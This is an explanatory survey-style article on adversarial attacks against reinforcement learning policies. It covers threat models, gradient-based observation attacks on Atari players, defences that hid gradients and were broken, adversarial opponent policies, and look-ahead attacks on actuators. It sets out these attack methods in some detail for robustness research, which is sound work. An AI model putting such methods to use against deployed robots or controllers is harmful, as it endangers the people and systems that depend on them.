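# White-box access to agent policies in attack research, and whether transparency helps attackers

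## Policies, environments and what an attacker may know

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers, driving software and power grid controllers. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Since 2017, researchers have published a long series of attacks designed to make trained policies fail. Many of them assume that the attacker knows the full policy, including its weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), and quite a few also assume that the attacker has a copy of the simulator in which the agent learned.

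These assumptions matter in practice because someone has to decide how open a policy should be. If an outside researcher can use the weights to find a flaw, an attacker with the same access can too. Who gains more depends on exactly what is disclosed and to whom.

### The agent loop

Suppose a small delivery robot steers along a corridor by camera. At each moment its environment, meaning everything it acts on, is in some state $s$, which covers the robot's actual position and speed and the positions of the walls and people. The robot has no direct access to that state. Its camera supplies an observation $x$, a single frame, and the policy $\pi$ converts the frame into a probability for each possible action $a$ (steer left, steer right, go straight). The robot takes one of these actions. The dynamics $T$, which cover the tyres' grip, the motor's response and everything else that governs what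 happens next, then determine the new state, and the loop repeats. During training there is also a reward $R$, such as one point per metre travelled and minus fifty for touching a wall.

Textbooks pack all this into a Markov decision process,

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than early reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Strictly speaking, a robot that sees only part of its corridor faces a *partially observable* process, which adds the possible observations and the odds of each one in each state. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial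 Attacks and Training*, use that fuller version throughout their survey of attacks.

The value function gives the discounted reward that a policy can expect to collect from a given state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The Q-function is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance, after which the policy takes over:

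$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

Attackers care about Q because it shows how much reward the agent can expect to lose from a single wrong action. Suppose the robot is a metre from a corner, where turning has a Q-value of 40 and going straight has a Q-value of −10. Going straight there loses 50 points. Halfway down an empty corridor, the Q-values of the same two actions might differ by less than a point, so an attacker who forces the wrong one achieves almost nothing.

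### Where an attack gets in

An attack on a policy is deliberate interference that makes it fail. The policy under attack, called the victim policy, has normally finished training and stays fixed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker might target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Changing the rewards has no effect after training, because the deployed policy no longer uses them, and an attacker who can rewrite the policy has no need to trick it.

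The most studied attacks alter the agent's observations. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an attacker could use malware in the software that processes camera images, or tamper with the images as they travel by radio from robot to computer. A patterned sticker on the corridor wall would not require breaking into either system. In each case the attack has to work through the policy. A doctored frame doesn't change the corridor itself, so it affects what happens next only if it changes the robot's action.

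An attacker can also corrupt the action instead of the camera input. Schott and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy picks a steering angle $\alpha$ while the wheels receive $\alpha + \epsilon$. The policy sees the true scene and may choose a good angle, but the car still leaves its intended path. Xiao and colleagues think a flaw in the Bluetooth link between controller and motor could be enough to allow such an attack.

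The third way to attack an agent is through the behaviour of another agent. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes attackers who act through an agent already in the environment, such as another car. The attacker does not touch the victim's sensors or motors. If the attacker trains the other agent to make one particular victim fail, using only that agent's ordinary moves, the result is an adversarial policy. To the victim, the other agent is part of the environment's dynamics, so the attack resembles cruder interference that Xiao and colleagues mention, such as changing the road surface or shifting the weight inside a robot.

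A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. For the corridor robot, the attacker could be someone who wants a collision, may put one sticker on one wall, and has downloaded the weights but has never seen the building. If the attacker had watched the robot for an hour instead of downloading the weights, this would be a very different problem, even with the same goal and the same sticker.

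### White, grey and black boxes

White-box access means knowing the victim policy's architecture and weights, which lets the attacker compute its internal values and gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The attacker can compute this for every pixel at once with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has to estimate the gradient by nudging pixels up and down and comparing the results. Xiao and colleagues note that the naive method takes $2n$ queries for $n$ input values, so a grey frame of 100 by 100 pixels would need 20,000 queries while the robot keeps moving. Better estimators need hundreds or thousands by Schott and colleagues' count, which is still far more than the two passes needed with the weights, so the first advantage of having the weights is speed.

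An attacker with black-box access sees at most the policy's inputs and actions. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) specifies that such an attacker does not know the training settings, the training rewards and value function, or the architecture, parameters and activations of the deployed network. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the victim's action probabilities or value estimates but not its weights.

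Authors do not apply these labels consistently. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists SA-RL, a 2021 attack that trains a network to distort what the victim observes, as black-box, although SA-RL relaxes the item on that list about training rewards and the value function. Xiao and colleagues class one of their own attacks as black-box, but it would be grey-box under the definitions above because it collects the victim's Q-value for every action rather than only observing what the victim does.

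### Knowing the policy and knowing the environment

"White-box" leaves unclear whether the attacker knows the environment as well as the policy, which is a worse ambiguity than where grey-box access begins. The term came from software testing and from attacks on classifiers, whose task ends when they give an answer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) accordingly defines white-box attacks by full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters, and does not list the environment. But an attack on an agent does its damage over time, as the environment responds to the agent's actions. An attacker with the weights can work out which sticker will make a robot veer left in a corridor. To work out whether the robot will then hit a wall or go through an open doorway, the attacker also needs the environment's dynamics or a simulator that reproduces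 them.

Papers on agents extend the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box to cover knowledge of the environment in different ways. Schott and colleagues say that a white-box attacker knows the policy, the value function and "possibly even the environment model". *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts partial information about either the agent or its training environment as grey-box. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues call an attacker black-box if it has the simulator but cannot see the policy. Such an attacker can use the simulator to train a surrogate policy, which stands in for the victim's and which the attacker can inspect. An attack computed on the surrogate may also work on the victim, an effect known as transfer.

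Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, did the useful thing and split the question up. They tabulated whether earlier attackers had the weights, the network structure, the training algorithm and the training environment. Huang and colleagues' black-box attackers turn out to have had the structure and the environment in both of their versions. Lin and colleagues, whose 2017 attack strikes only at chosen moments, are the opposite case, with weights and structure but no environment. (Even this table needs care. It marks another pair of authors, Behzadan and Munir, as having neither weights nor structure, while the text of the same paper says that their attacker could periodically sample both.)

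Zhao and colleagues' own attacker has none of the four. It watches recordings of the victim at play and trains a network to predict the next action. The predictions were right 97% of the time on the Atari game Pong and 86% on Space Invaders. Disturbances computed from that network lowered the victim's score, but often only marginally more than random noise did. Zhao and colleagues also found this weakness in earlier attacks that assumed the attacker knew more, and argued that those studies should have used random noise as the baseline. Throughout this literature, a drop in score is little evidence that the attacker's knowledge helped unless someone has also tried the attack without it.

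One of Xiao and colleagues' attacks is an example of the remaining combination, in which the attacker has access to both the weights and the environment. They train a second network to generate disturbances, using the victim's weights and the rewards that follow each disturbance, so the attacker has to run the victim in its environment many times.

| | Has a copy of the environment | Has no copy |
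|---|---|---|
| **Has the policy's weights** | Xiao and colleagues: a network trained against the victim to disturb its observations | Lin and colleagues: disturbances at chosen moments |
| **Lacks the policy's weights** | Huang and colleagues: a surrogate trained in the victim's simulator | Zhao and colleagues: a predictor trained on recordings |

The grid's categories are not sharply separated, because an attacker can approximate access they lack. Lin and colleagues had no simulator, so they trained a model to predict future video frames and thereby learned a rough version of the dynamics from observation. Similarly, a surrogate can stand in for the victim's policy. Recent papers are more explicit about both kinds of access. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which designs a printed patch to confuse camera-guided robot arms, states that its attacker has white-box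 access to a surrogate and a simulator, including camera parameters and object positions, but uses no parameters, gradients or feedback from the victims. The attack therefore belongs in the lower left cell, even though it is developed with white-box methods.

### Five kinds of transparency

"Transparent" is no more precise than "white-box". At least five different things go by that name, and they put different information into different hands.

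If developers publish a policy's weights, anyone can run a private copy as often as they like, compute gradients, and train an opponent against it without querying the owner's copy. Publication is also permanent in practice, since nobody can recall a downloaded file.

A developer can instead expose the agent's internal state while it runs. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) studies an attacker who sees the victim's internal state at each step, in time to act on it. For the corridor robot, this would be like reading a live display of how highly the policy rates each direction, just before the robot moves. The attacker need not have the weights, but gets information specific to the robot's current situation.

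Explanations are a third kind. They are outputs that show which inputs, moments or rules mattered to a policy's behaviour. Examples in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) include maps of the pixels that influence an Atari-playing agent, and StateMask, which trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this hardly lowers the final reward. The remaining steps are the critical ones. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers commonly remove the features or moments it marks as critical and measure how far performance falls, a procedure that is already close to an attack.

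Some policies need no separate explanation because a person can read them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, train small decision trees, linear formulas and compact networks to imitate large networks, then write them out as plain programs. One of their policies drives MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The program computes three scores from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest:

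- push left: $0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$
- no push: $-0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$
- push right: $-0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$

With $p = -0.5$, near the valley floor, the left and right scores are equal at a velocity of about −0.009. The car pushes left just below that velocity and right just above it, so a tiny error in the velocity reading reverses the push. An attacker can calculate this point by hand, as can an engineer who wants to fix it, and software that checks a policy exhaustively can also find it. Kohler and colleagues, however, cite the objection that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network, and they measure size and computing time instead of judging readability by the type of policy.

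The last kind is access granted to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI systems in general and adds two categories to the usual ones. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any computation on the system, including gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. The paper does not list simulators, but an agent's simulator would belong in this second category.

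Who gains from each kind of transparency depends a good deal on who could already see inside the model. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* argues that white-box attack methods favour the defence, because a model's creators generally have such access and its attackers do not. This holds while the weights stay private. Publishing them gives attackers the same access, while the developers gain only other people's scrutiny. Developers as well as attackers learn something from a readable policy, because developers can hold every weight of a large network and still have no idea what it will do. Giving auditors access should help an attacker only if that access leaks. In a competitive game, even full knowledge of a policy is of limited use to an opponent. The most an opponent can gain from it beyond the value of the game is the policy's exploitability, which is zero for some policies. Each kind of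 transparency therefore has to be assessed separately, by what it newly allows attackers and defenders to do.

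## The 2017 attacks on Atari players and the reasons for assuming full access

Most of *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) concerns an attacker who has the architecture and weights of a program that plays Atari games, and who can slightly change each frame before the program receives it. The attacker does not alter the game or the controls. Researchers call this an observation attack. Huang and colleagues borrowed the method from research on image classifiers.

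### One step along the gradient

The method is called the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a fact about linear functions. Suppose a network's output were just a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^{\top}x$, and an attacker could move each input up or down by at most $\epsilon$. To push the output up as far as possible, the attacker should raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a small enough step it behaves much like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. The change to the input is then

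$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation works well because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The method is exact for logistic regression, and they also tested it on a logistic regression classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

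The formula needs a correct answer $y$, and nobody has labelled the right move for every frame of a Pong game. Huang and colleagues used the policy's own favourite action instead. If $a^*$ is the action to which the policy gives the highest probability, the loss is

$$J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x).$$

If the corridor robot from the previous section gives "left" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. An altered frame that cuts the probability to 0.3 raises the loss to 1.20.

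This choice assumes that the policy plays well, since an attack on a bad player would push it away from its mistakes too. The loss measures only how far the policy has moved from its preferred action, not how much the new action lowers the score. The attacker therefore needs the weights and the current frame, but no copy of the game.

One of the three kinds of player needed an extra step. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the Q-value of every action and always takes the highest. Its output jumps from one action to another at certain points and is flat everywhere else, so for almost any frame the gradient is zero and the method has nothing to follow. Huang and colleagues got round this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

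$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)}}.$$

The softmax turns Q-values of 2.0 and 1.5 for two actions into probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, and a small change to any pixel shifts these probabilities slightly. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the disturbance. During play, the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### What the gradient is worth

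Each player's input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey from 0 to 1, which makes $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers. Imagine a linear policy for Pong with that many inputs, whose output is its score for moving up minus its score for moving down, and let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight and changes each input by 0.001 moves the output by

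$$28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.28.$$

An attacker who picks the signs at random gets contributions that mostly cancel. The sum of $n$ random terms of $+1$ or $-1$ typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, which here is 168, so the typical shift is

$$168 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0017.$$

The two disturbances change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one has 168 times the effect of the random one. If the policy favours "up" by 0.1, the aligned disturbance easily reverses the decision, while the random one would do so only if its effect were about sixty times larger than usual.

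The advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it depends heavily on the kind of policy. The MountainCar program in the previous section takes only two inputs, position and velocity, so an attacker who knows nothing about it can try all four combinations of signs. A policy that takes images as input has far too many combinations for an attacker to guess.

Real networks differ from this example because their gradients are uneven and change from frame to frame. The arithmetic still shows why a comparison with random noise matters so much in these experiments, and Huang and colleagues did not report one. Zhao and colleagues later criticized this line of work in general for the same omission.

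### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues trained and attacked players of four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the players with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly: TRPO, which limits how far each update may change the policy, and A3C, which runs many copies of the learner in parallel. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept those that scored within 80% of the best, and attacked at most three. Each reported score is an average over only ten games, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

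They also limited the attacker in three ways, each with its own measure of a disturbance's size. The limits below are for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 28,224 inputs.

| Limit | What it restricts | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | The largest change to any one input | 0.001 |
| $\ell_2$ | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.168 |
| $\ell_1$ | The sum of the sizes of all changes | 28.2 |

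Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker changes every input by a tiny amount. Under the $\ell_1$ limit of 28.2, the attacker can instead turn 28 inputs, about one in a thousand, from black to white. In the linear example, where all weights have the same size, each of the three limits allows a shift of 0.28. When some weights are much larger than others, the $\ell_1$ attacker can concentrate the changes on the inputs with large weights. If 28 inputs had weights of 0.1, the shift could reach 2.8.

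With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. An ordinary image file stores each pixel in 256 steps, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the frame is saved that way. The $\ell_1$ attacks, which are easier to see, did the most damage for the same $\epsilon$. In one Pong frame, the most effective change within the limit was to paint a fake ball below the real one, and the player missed.

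Policies from all three training algorithms were vulnerable. The DQN players were the most vulnerable, especially to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Without the softmax, the standard method would have produced a gradient of zero nearly everywhere on the DQN players, and someone using it might have concluded that they were the safest of the three.

### Attacks without the weights

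Huang and colleagues then tested two kinds of attacker with less knowledge. The first has access to the game and knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm with its settings, but not the victim's random starting weights. This attacker trains a surrogate policy in the same way and computes the disturbances on that. The second doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings either, so it might compute disturbances on an A3C player and use them against a DQN player.

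The attacks got weaker at each stage. In most games, even the attacker who did not know the training algorithm could lower the score significantly, particularly with a larger $\epsilon$. With $\ell_1$ attacks, this attacker did nearly as well as one who had the victim's own weights in most combinations of game and algorithm. A plausible explanation, which Huang and colleagues did not test, is that good Pong players all have to track the ball, so a fake ball that fools one is likely to fool another, whereas a pattern of 28,224 tiny changes depends more on the details of one network.

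The victim's weights helped the attacker less than a comparison between a known gradient and pure guesswork might suggest, because an attacker who has the game can train their own player and do far better than guess. Training one player took about two days on rented machines. Having the victim's weights saves that time, removes the need for the game, and makes the subtler attacks noticeably stronger.

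### Worst cases and likely attackers

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that in practice an attacker often lacks full access to the victim's network. Researchers have assumed full access anyway for several reasons, which support two kinds of claim. One is about worst-case robustness, or how much damage the most harmful disturbance of a given size can do, whoever might find it. The other is about likely attacks, given what people are able and inclined to do.

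The simplest reason is the amount of computation required. Huang and colleagues chose the fast gradient sign method because it needs little computation, and accepted that it would succeed somewhat less often than slower methods. Schott and colleagues estimate that iterative versions, which recompute the gradient at each of many small steps, need tens to hundreds of passes through the network, and the most thorough standard battery of attacks needs thousands or more. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that white-box tests became popular because their attacks are strong, which makes them the most accurate measure of a defence. It adds that researchers could adopt these tests widely because others had published their models and defences.

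This reason for assuming full access concerns the worst case. If an attack that needs little compute succeeds, the policy can fail under changes of that size, but when a single gradient step fails, an attack that uses more compute may still succeed. Easily computed gradients make an attack more likely only where the attacker already has the weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A more principled reason comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that it would cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning and argue that anyone who proposes a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how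 it works. They allow the defender a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

A policy's weights could serve as the key only if they met those conditions, and they meet neither well. A developer can retrain a leaked Atari player in two days, but the transfer experiments show that attacks computed on the old weights would often work on the new ones. Extraction is also a problem, because every action reveals something about the policy, which is how Zhao and colleagues could train their predictor on recordings alone.

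Kerckhoffs's rule is that designers should plan as if the enemy had the machine. This supports testing for the worst case, in which the attacker has the weights, but it doesn't imply that attackers will get the weights or that anyone should publish them. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, but that the reverse does not hold.

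*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues against requiring white-box tests for every defence. Where security matters and the defender keeps the system private, it says, an attacker would need a well-placed insider to gain full knowledge of the classifier and its defence, so a fair test should also count the measures that catch insiders. It adds that a defence can include randomness that even an insider cannot predict. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, provided the attacker knows the probabilities. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a test. The insider argument is a good reason not to treat a white-box result as a forecast, but a weaker reason to skip the white-box test, because nobody can say how much protection secrecy provides without knowing what would happen if it failed.

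### Defences that hid the gradient

The strongest evidence for testing with full knowledge comes from defences that failed after getting no such test, or a poor one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims or evidence, but no mathematical proof, that they would withstand a white-box attacker. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

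A defence can spoil the gradient in several ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way round each:

- *Steps.* One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient vanishes. The attackers ran the real encoding forwards, but treated each step as a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient backwards. The designers' own attack had left the encoded classifier right on 50% of images when each pixel could change by 0.031, and the new attack left it right on none.
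- *Randomness.* Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. They did not need to know which choice the defence would make for any given image.
- *Depth.* PixelDefend passed each image through a long calculation to clean it, which shrank or inflated the gradient until it was useless. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack. With an approximate gradient for the cleaning step, the attackers brought it down to 9%.

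The smooth ramp closely resembles the softmax that Huang and colleagues used on DQN a year earlier. In both cases, the victim's output has flat stretches and jumps, which block the attacker's calculation without making the victim any more stable.

The designers' own results had contained a warning sign. They had combined the ones-and-zeros encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, and reported 80% accuracy against white-box attacks but only 67% against attacks transferred from a different network. A fully informed attacker should do at least as well as a less informed one, so the white-box attack must have been weaker than it could have been. The improved attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

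The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. The stronger one gave modest but real protection, still classifying 47% of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

The designers of these defences had full access to their own networks and still missed the attacks, because they mostly ran methods that did not suit the defence. A white-box test can therefore be nearly worthless, so Carlini and colleagues ask for attacks built against the particular defence. The defences' failures mainly support claims about worst-case robustness, but they also have some bearing on likely attacks, since the transferred attack did real damage without the victim's weights. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box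 Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that in their experience defences that fail against white-box attackers tend to fail against black-box ones too. This rule of thumb comes from breaking many defences, all of them for classifiers.

### Testing by developers

Developers have full access to their own policies, so the white-box assumption is true when they test them. Schott and colleagues call the white-box attacker an idealised scenario and value it mainly as a way to find and repair weaknesses before deployment. An attacker with gradients can search for failures that are too rare for random testing to find reliably. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

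Gradients also help defenders train networks to resist attacks. A digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. A network of the same kind trained on such images got 17.9% wrong, while one trained with random noise of the same size on each pixel still got 86.2% wrong. Random noise is a weak form of training for the same mathematical reason that guessing is hopeless for an attacker.

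This reason for assuming full access concerns only worst cases, because the attacker is working for the defender. It applies whether or not anyone else ever gets the weights. The section on football agents discusses the broader argument that white-box methods favour defenders overall.

### How an attacker might get the weights

Only one of the usual reasons for assuming full access is directly about likely attacks: weights leak, developers publish them, and outsiders can imitate the policy. The strength of this reason depends on the policy. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them has white-box access. If the policy runs on a robot, a buyer or thief can try to read the weights from the robot's memory. If it runs only on the developer's servers, an attacker would probably need an insider or a break-in to get them.

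Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Minimalistic Attacks* that the white-box assumption gives attackers too much access, because most systems do not release their structure or weights and only let outsiders submit inputs. But their experiments show that attackers can still do a lot without white-box access. Their attacker has grey-box access because it sees the probability of each action when it submits a frame. It uses an evolutionary search to choose which pixels to change. In Breakout, changing a single pixel of the input significantly lowered the scores of policies trained with four different algorithms.

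An attacker who trains an imitation of a policy can get gradients without a leaked copy of the original, but the resulting attack is weaker. Huang and colleagues also needed a copy of the game to train their surrogates, which is easy to get for Atari but would be much harder to get for a delivery robot's corridor. Later attackers have needed less, as the section on secret policies describes. White-box results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what an imitator could achieve with the same method and the same size of disturbance. How close a real attacker gets to that limit has to be measured for each policy.

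### Editing the raw input

The attacks on Atari players also require someone to alter the numbers that enter the network. Gleave (2020) argues in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that real attackers can rarely do this, an objection that would hold even if every policy's weights were public. For example, other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees, but they cannot add noise to pixels of their choice or make a building disappear. Qu and colleagues similarly object to attacks that alter every pixel of every frame.

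This objection applies especially to the 0.001 result. Changes that small are lost when an image is stored in an ordinary format, so no sticker or patch of paint could deliver them through a camera that records in that format. The attacker would have to make them inside the software, after the image has been converted to more precise numbers. Someone with that much control could probably replace the whole frame or the agent's action.

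Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes are a poor match for real threats. They reply that a system which fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, so robustness to small changes is a useful goal, though not a sufficient one. They also say that a study's method should depend on its purpose. Someone protecting a spam filter should ask what spammers can do, while someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a car's vision can give the attacker more power than any real person has. They doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash.

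The second part of the reply is sound if the study claims only what it measured. The first part is a judgement about how networks behave and does not follow from logic. An attacker with a sticker can make large changes in one place but cannot make thousands of coordinated tiny ones, so neither attacker can do everything the other can. A policy could in principle fail against the tiny changes and withstand the sticker.

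The $\ell_1$ results give the judgement some support. Those attacks made large changes to a few pixels, which is closer to what a physical object does, and they were the most damaging and the least dependent on the victim's weights. The attacker still chose exactly where to put each change, in frame after frame. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but did not test this.

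Gleave and his colleagues trained adversarial policies to play against simulated humanoid robots. These opponents could affect what a victim observed only by moving their own bodies. In a penalty shoot-out, the opponent learned to lie on the ground in positions that made the victim play badly, without touching it. When the researchers replaced the victim's reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, ordinary one, the victim became far harder to beat. The victims failed under physically possible observations, and the opponents learned to beat them from the results of their games, without gradients from the victims' networks.

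## Look-ahead attacks on actuators and the need for a copy of the environment

The gradient attack on Atari players ignores how many points each disturbance makes the player lose, so it needs no copy of the game. An attacker who wants to do the most damage with a limited amount of disturbance has to know where each disturbance leads. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) tests how much this matters by comparing two attacks. Both use the same weights, but only one of the attacks simulates ahead.

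Both attacks add a small amount to the signal sent to an actuator, such as a motor or thruster, so they disturb the victim's actions rather than its observations.

### Two attackers with the same weights

Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to three things:

- *The action stream.* The attacker can alter each action within set limits, and the victim has no active defence.
- *The training environment.* The attacker can run it forwards to plan a series of disturbances.
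- *The victim's network.* The attacker can use it to predict the victim's undisturbed actions and to compute gradients.

The victim's weights matter less in an actuator attack than in an observation attack, because the disturbance reaches the actuator without passing through the policy. The attacker uses the weights to predict what the victim will do next and to stand in for the reward function. If the victim estimates Q-values, the attacker looks for actions with low ones. If it outputs action probabilities, the attacker treats improbable actions as bad ones. This is only a rough guide, because a policy may strongly prefer one of two equally good routes.

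Let $a_j$ be the action that the policy chooses at step $j$, $\delta_j$ the disturbance, and $N$ the last step of the episode. The myopic attacker plans one disturbance at a time:

$$\min_{\delta_t}\; R(s_t, a_t+\delta_t) + \sum_{j=t+1}^{N} R(s_j,a_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_p \le b.$$

The look-ahead attacker plans a whole series, over a window whose length depends on the horizon $H$:

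$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H}}\; \sum_{j=t}^{N} R(s_j, a_j+\delta_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|(\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H})\|_{p,q} \le B,$$

where $\delta_j = 0$ at every step after the window ends.

The limit $b$ applies separately at each step, so the myopic attacker cannot carry any unused part of it forward. The look-ahead attacker has a total budget $B$ to divide over the window. The letter $p$ denotes how the size of a disturbance is measured across the actuators at one step, and $q$ denotes how those sizes are combined over time.

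Suppose a window lasts three steps. The victim is a robot that crosses an open floor during the first two and reaches a narrow doorway at the third. Each unit of disturbance lowers its score by 1 point on the open floor and 5 points at the doorway. An attacker who spreads three units evenly across the steps lowers the score by $1 + 1 + 5 = 7$ points. An attacker who can simulate ahead uses all three at the doorway and lowers it by $3 \times 5 = 15$. Both attackers have the weights, so the extra 8 points come entirely from knowing that the doorway is coming.

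The forecast has to rank the steps correctly, but its values don't have to be accurate. If the attacker's simulation put the three losses at 2, 2 and 3, the attacker would still save everything for the third step, and the victim would lose 15. But if the forecast wrongly ranked the first step highest, the victim would lose only 3, which is worse for the attacker than spreading the attack evenly.

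### The look-ahead algorithm

At each step of the episode, the attack of Lee and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start a copy of the environment with the same random seed as the victim's, so that everything left to chance turns out the same way. Replay all the actions so far, which brings the copy to the victim's present state.
2. Let a copy of the policy choose an action there. Compute the change to that action that would lower the stand-in reward fastest, and record it as a proposed disturbance. Advance the copy by one step, and repeat until the end of the window.
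3. Scale down the sizes of the proposed disturbances until together they fit the remaining budget. This gives each step its allowance.
4. Shrink each proposed disturbance to its allowance.
5. Apply only the first one to the victim's actual action. Subtract its size from the budget, shorten the window by one step and plan again. When the window runs out, start a new one with a full budget.

The attacker has to replan at every step because the simulation is simplified. In the pseudocode, the copy of the environment advances with the victim's undisturbed actions, so its predictions leave out the effect of the planned disturbances. Each new plan starts from the victim's true state, which limits the error.

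Replaying the past is slow, adding about half a million steps over a 1,000-step episode. Lee and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by reading the current state directly, or by observing it in a real system. The attacker has no similar way to avoid needing the random seed, because nobody can restart a real corridor with the same people walking through it.

### What simulating ahead gained

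Lee and colleagues attacked policies on five simulated control tasks. They trained the policies with PPO, a successor to TRPO, and with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that they adapted to actuators with a continuous range.

| Task | Training algorithm | Total budgets $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | PPO and Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 |
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 7, 8, 9 |
| Bipedal Walker | Double DQN | 3, 4, 5 |
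| Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker | PPO | 2, 3, 4 |

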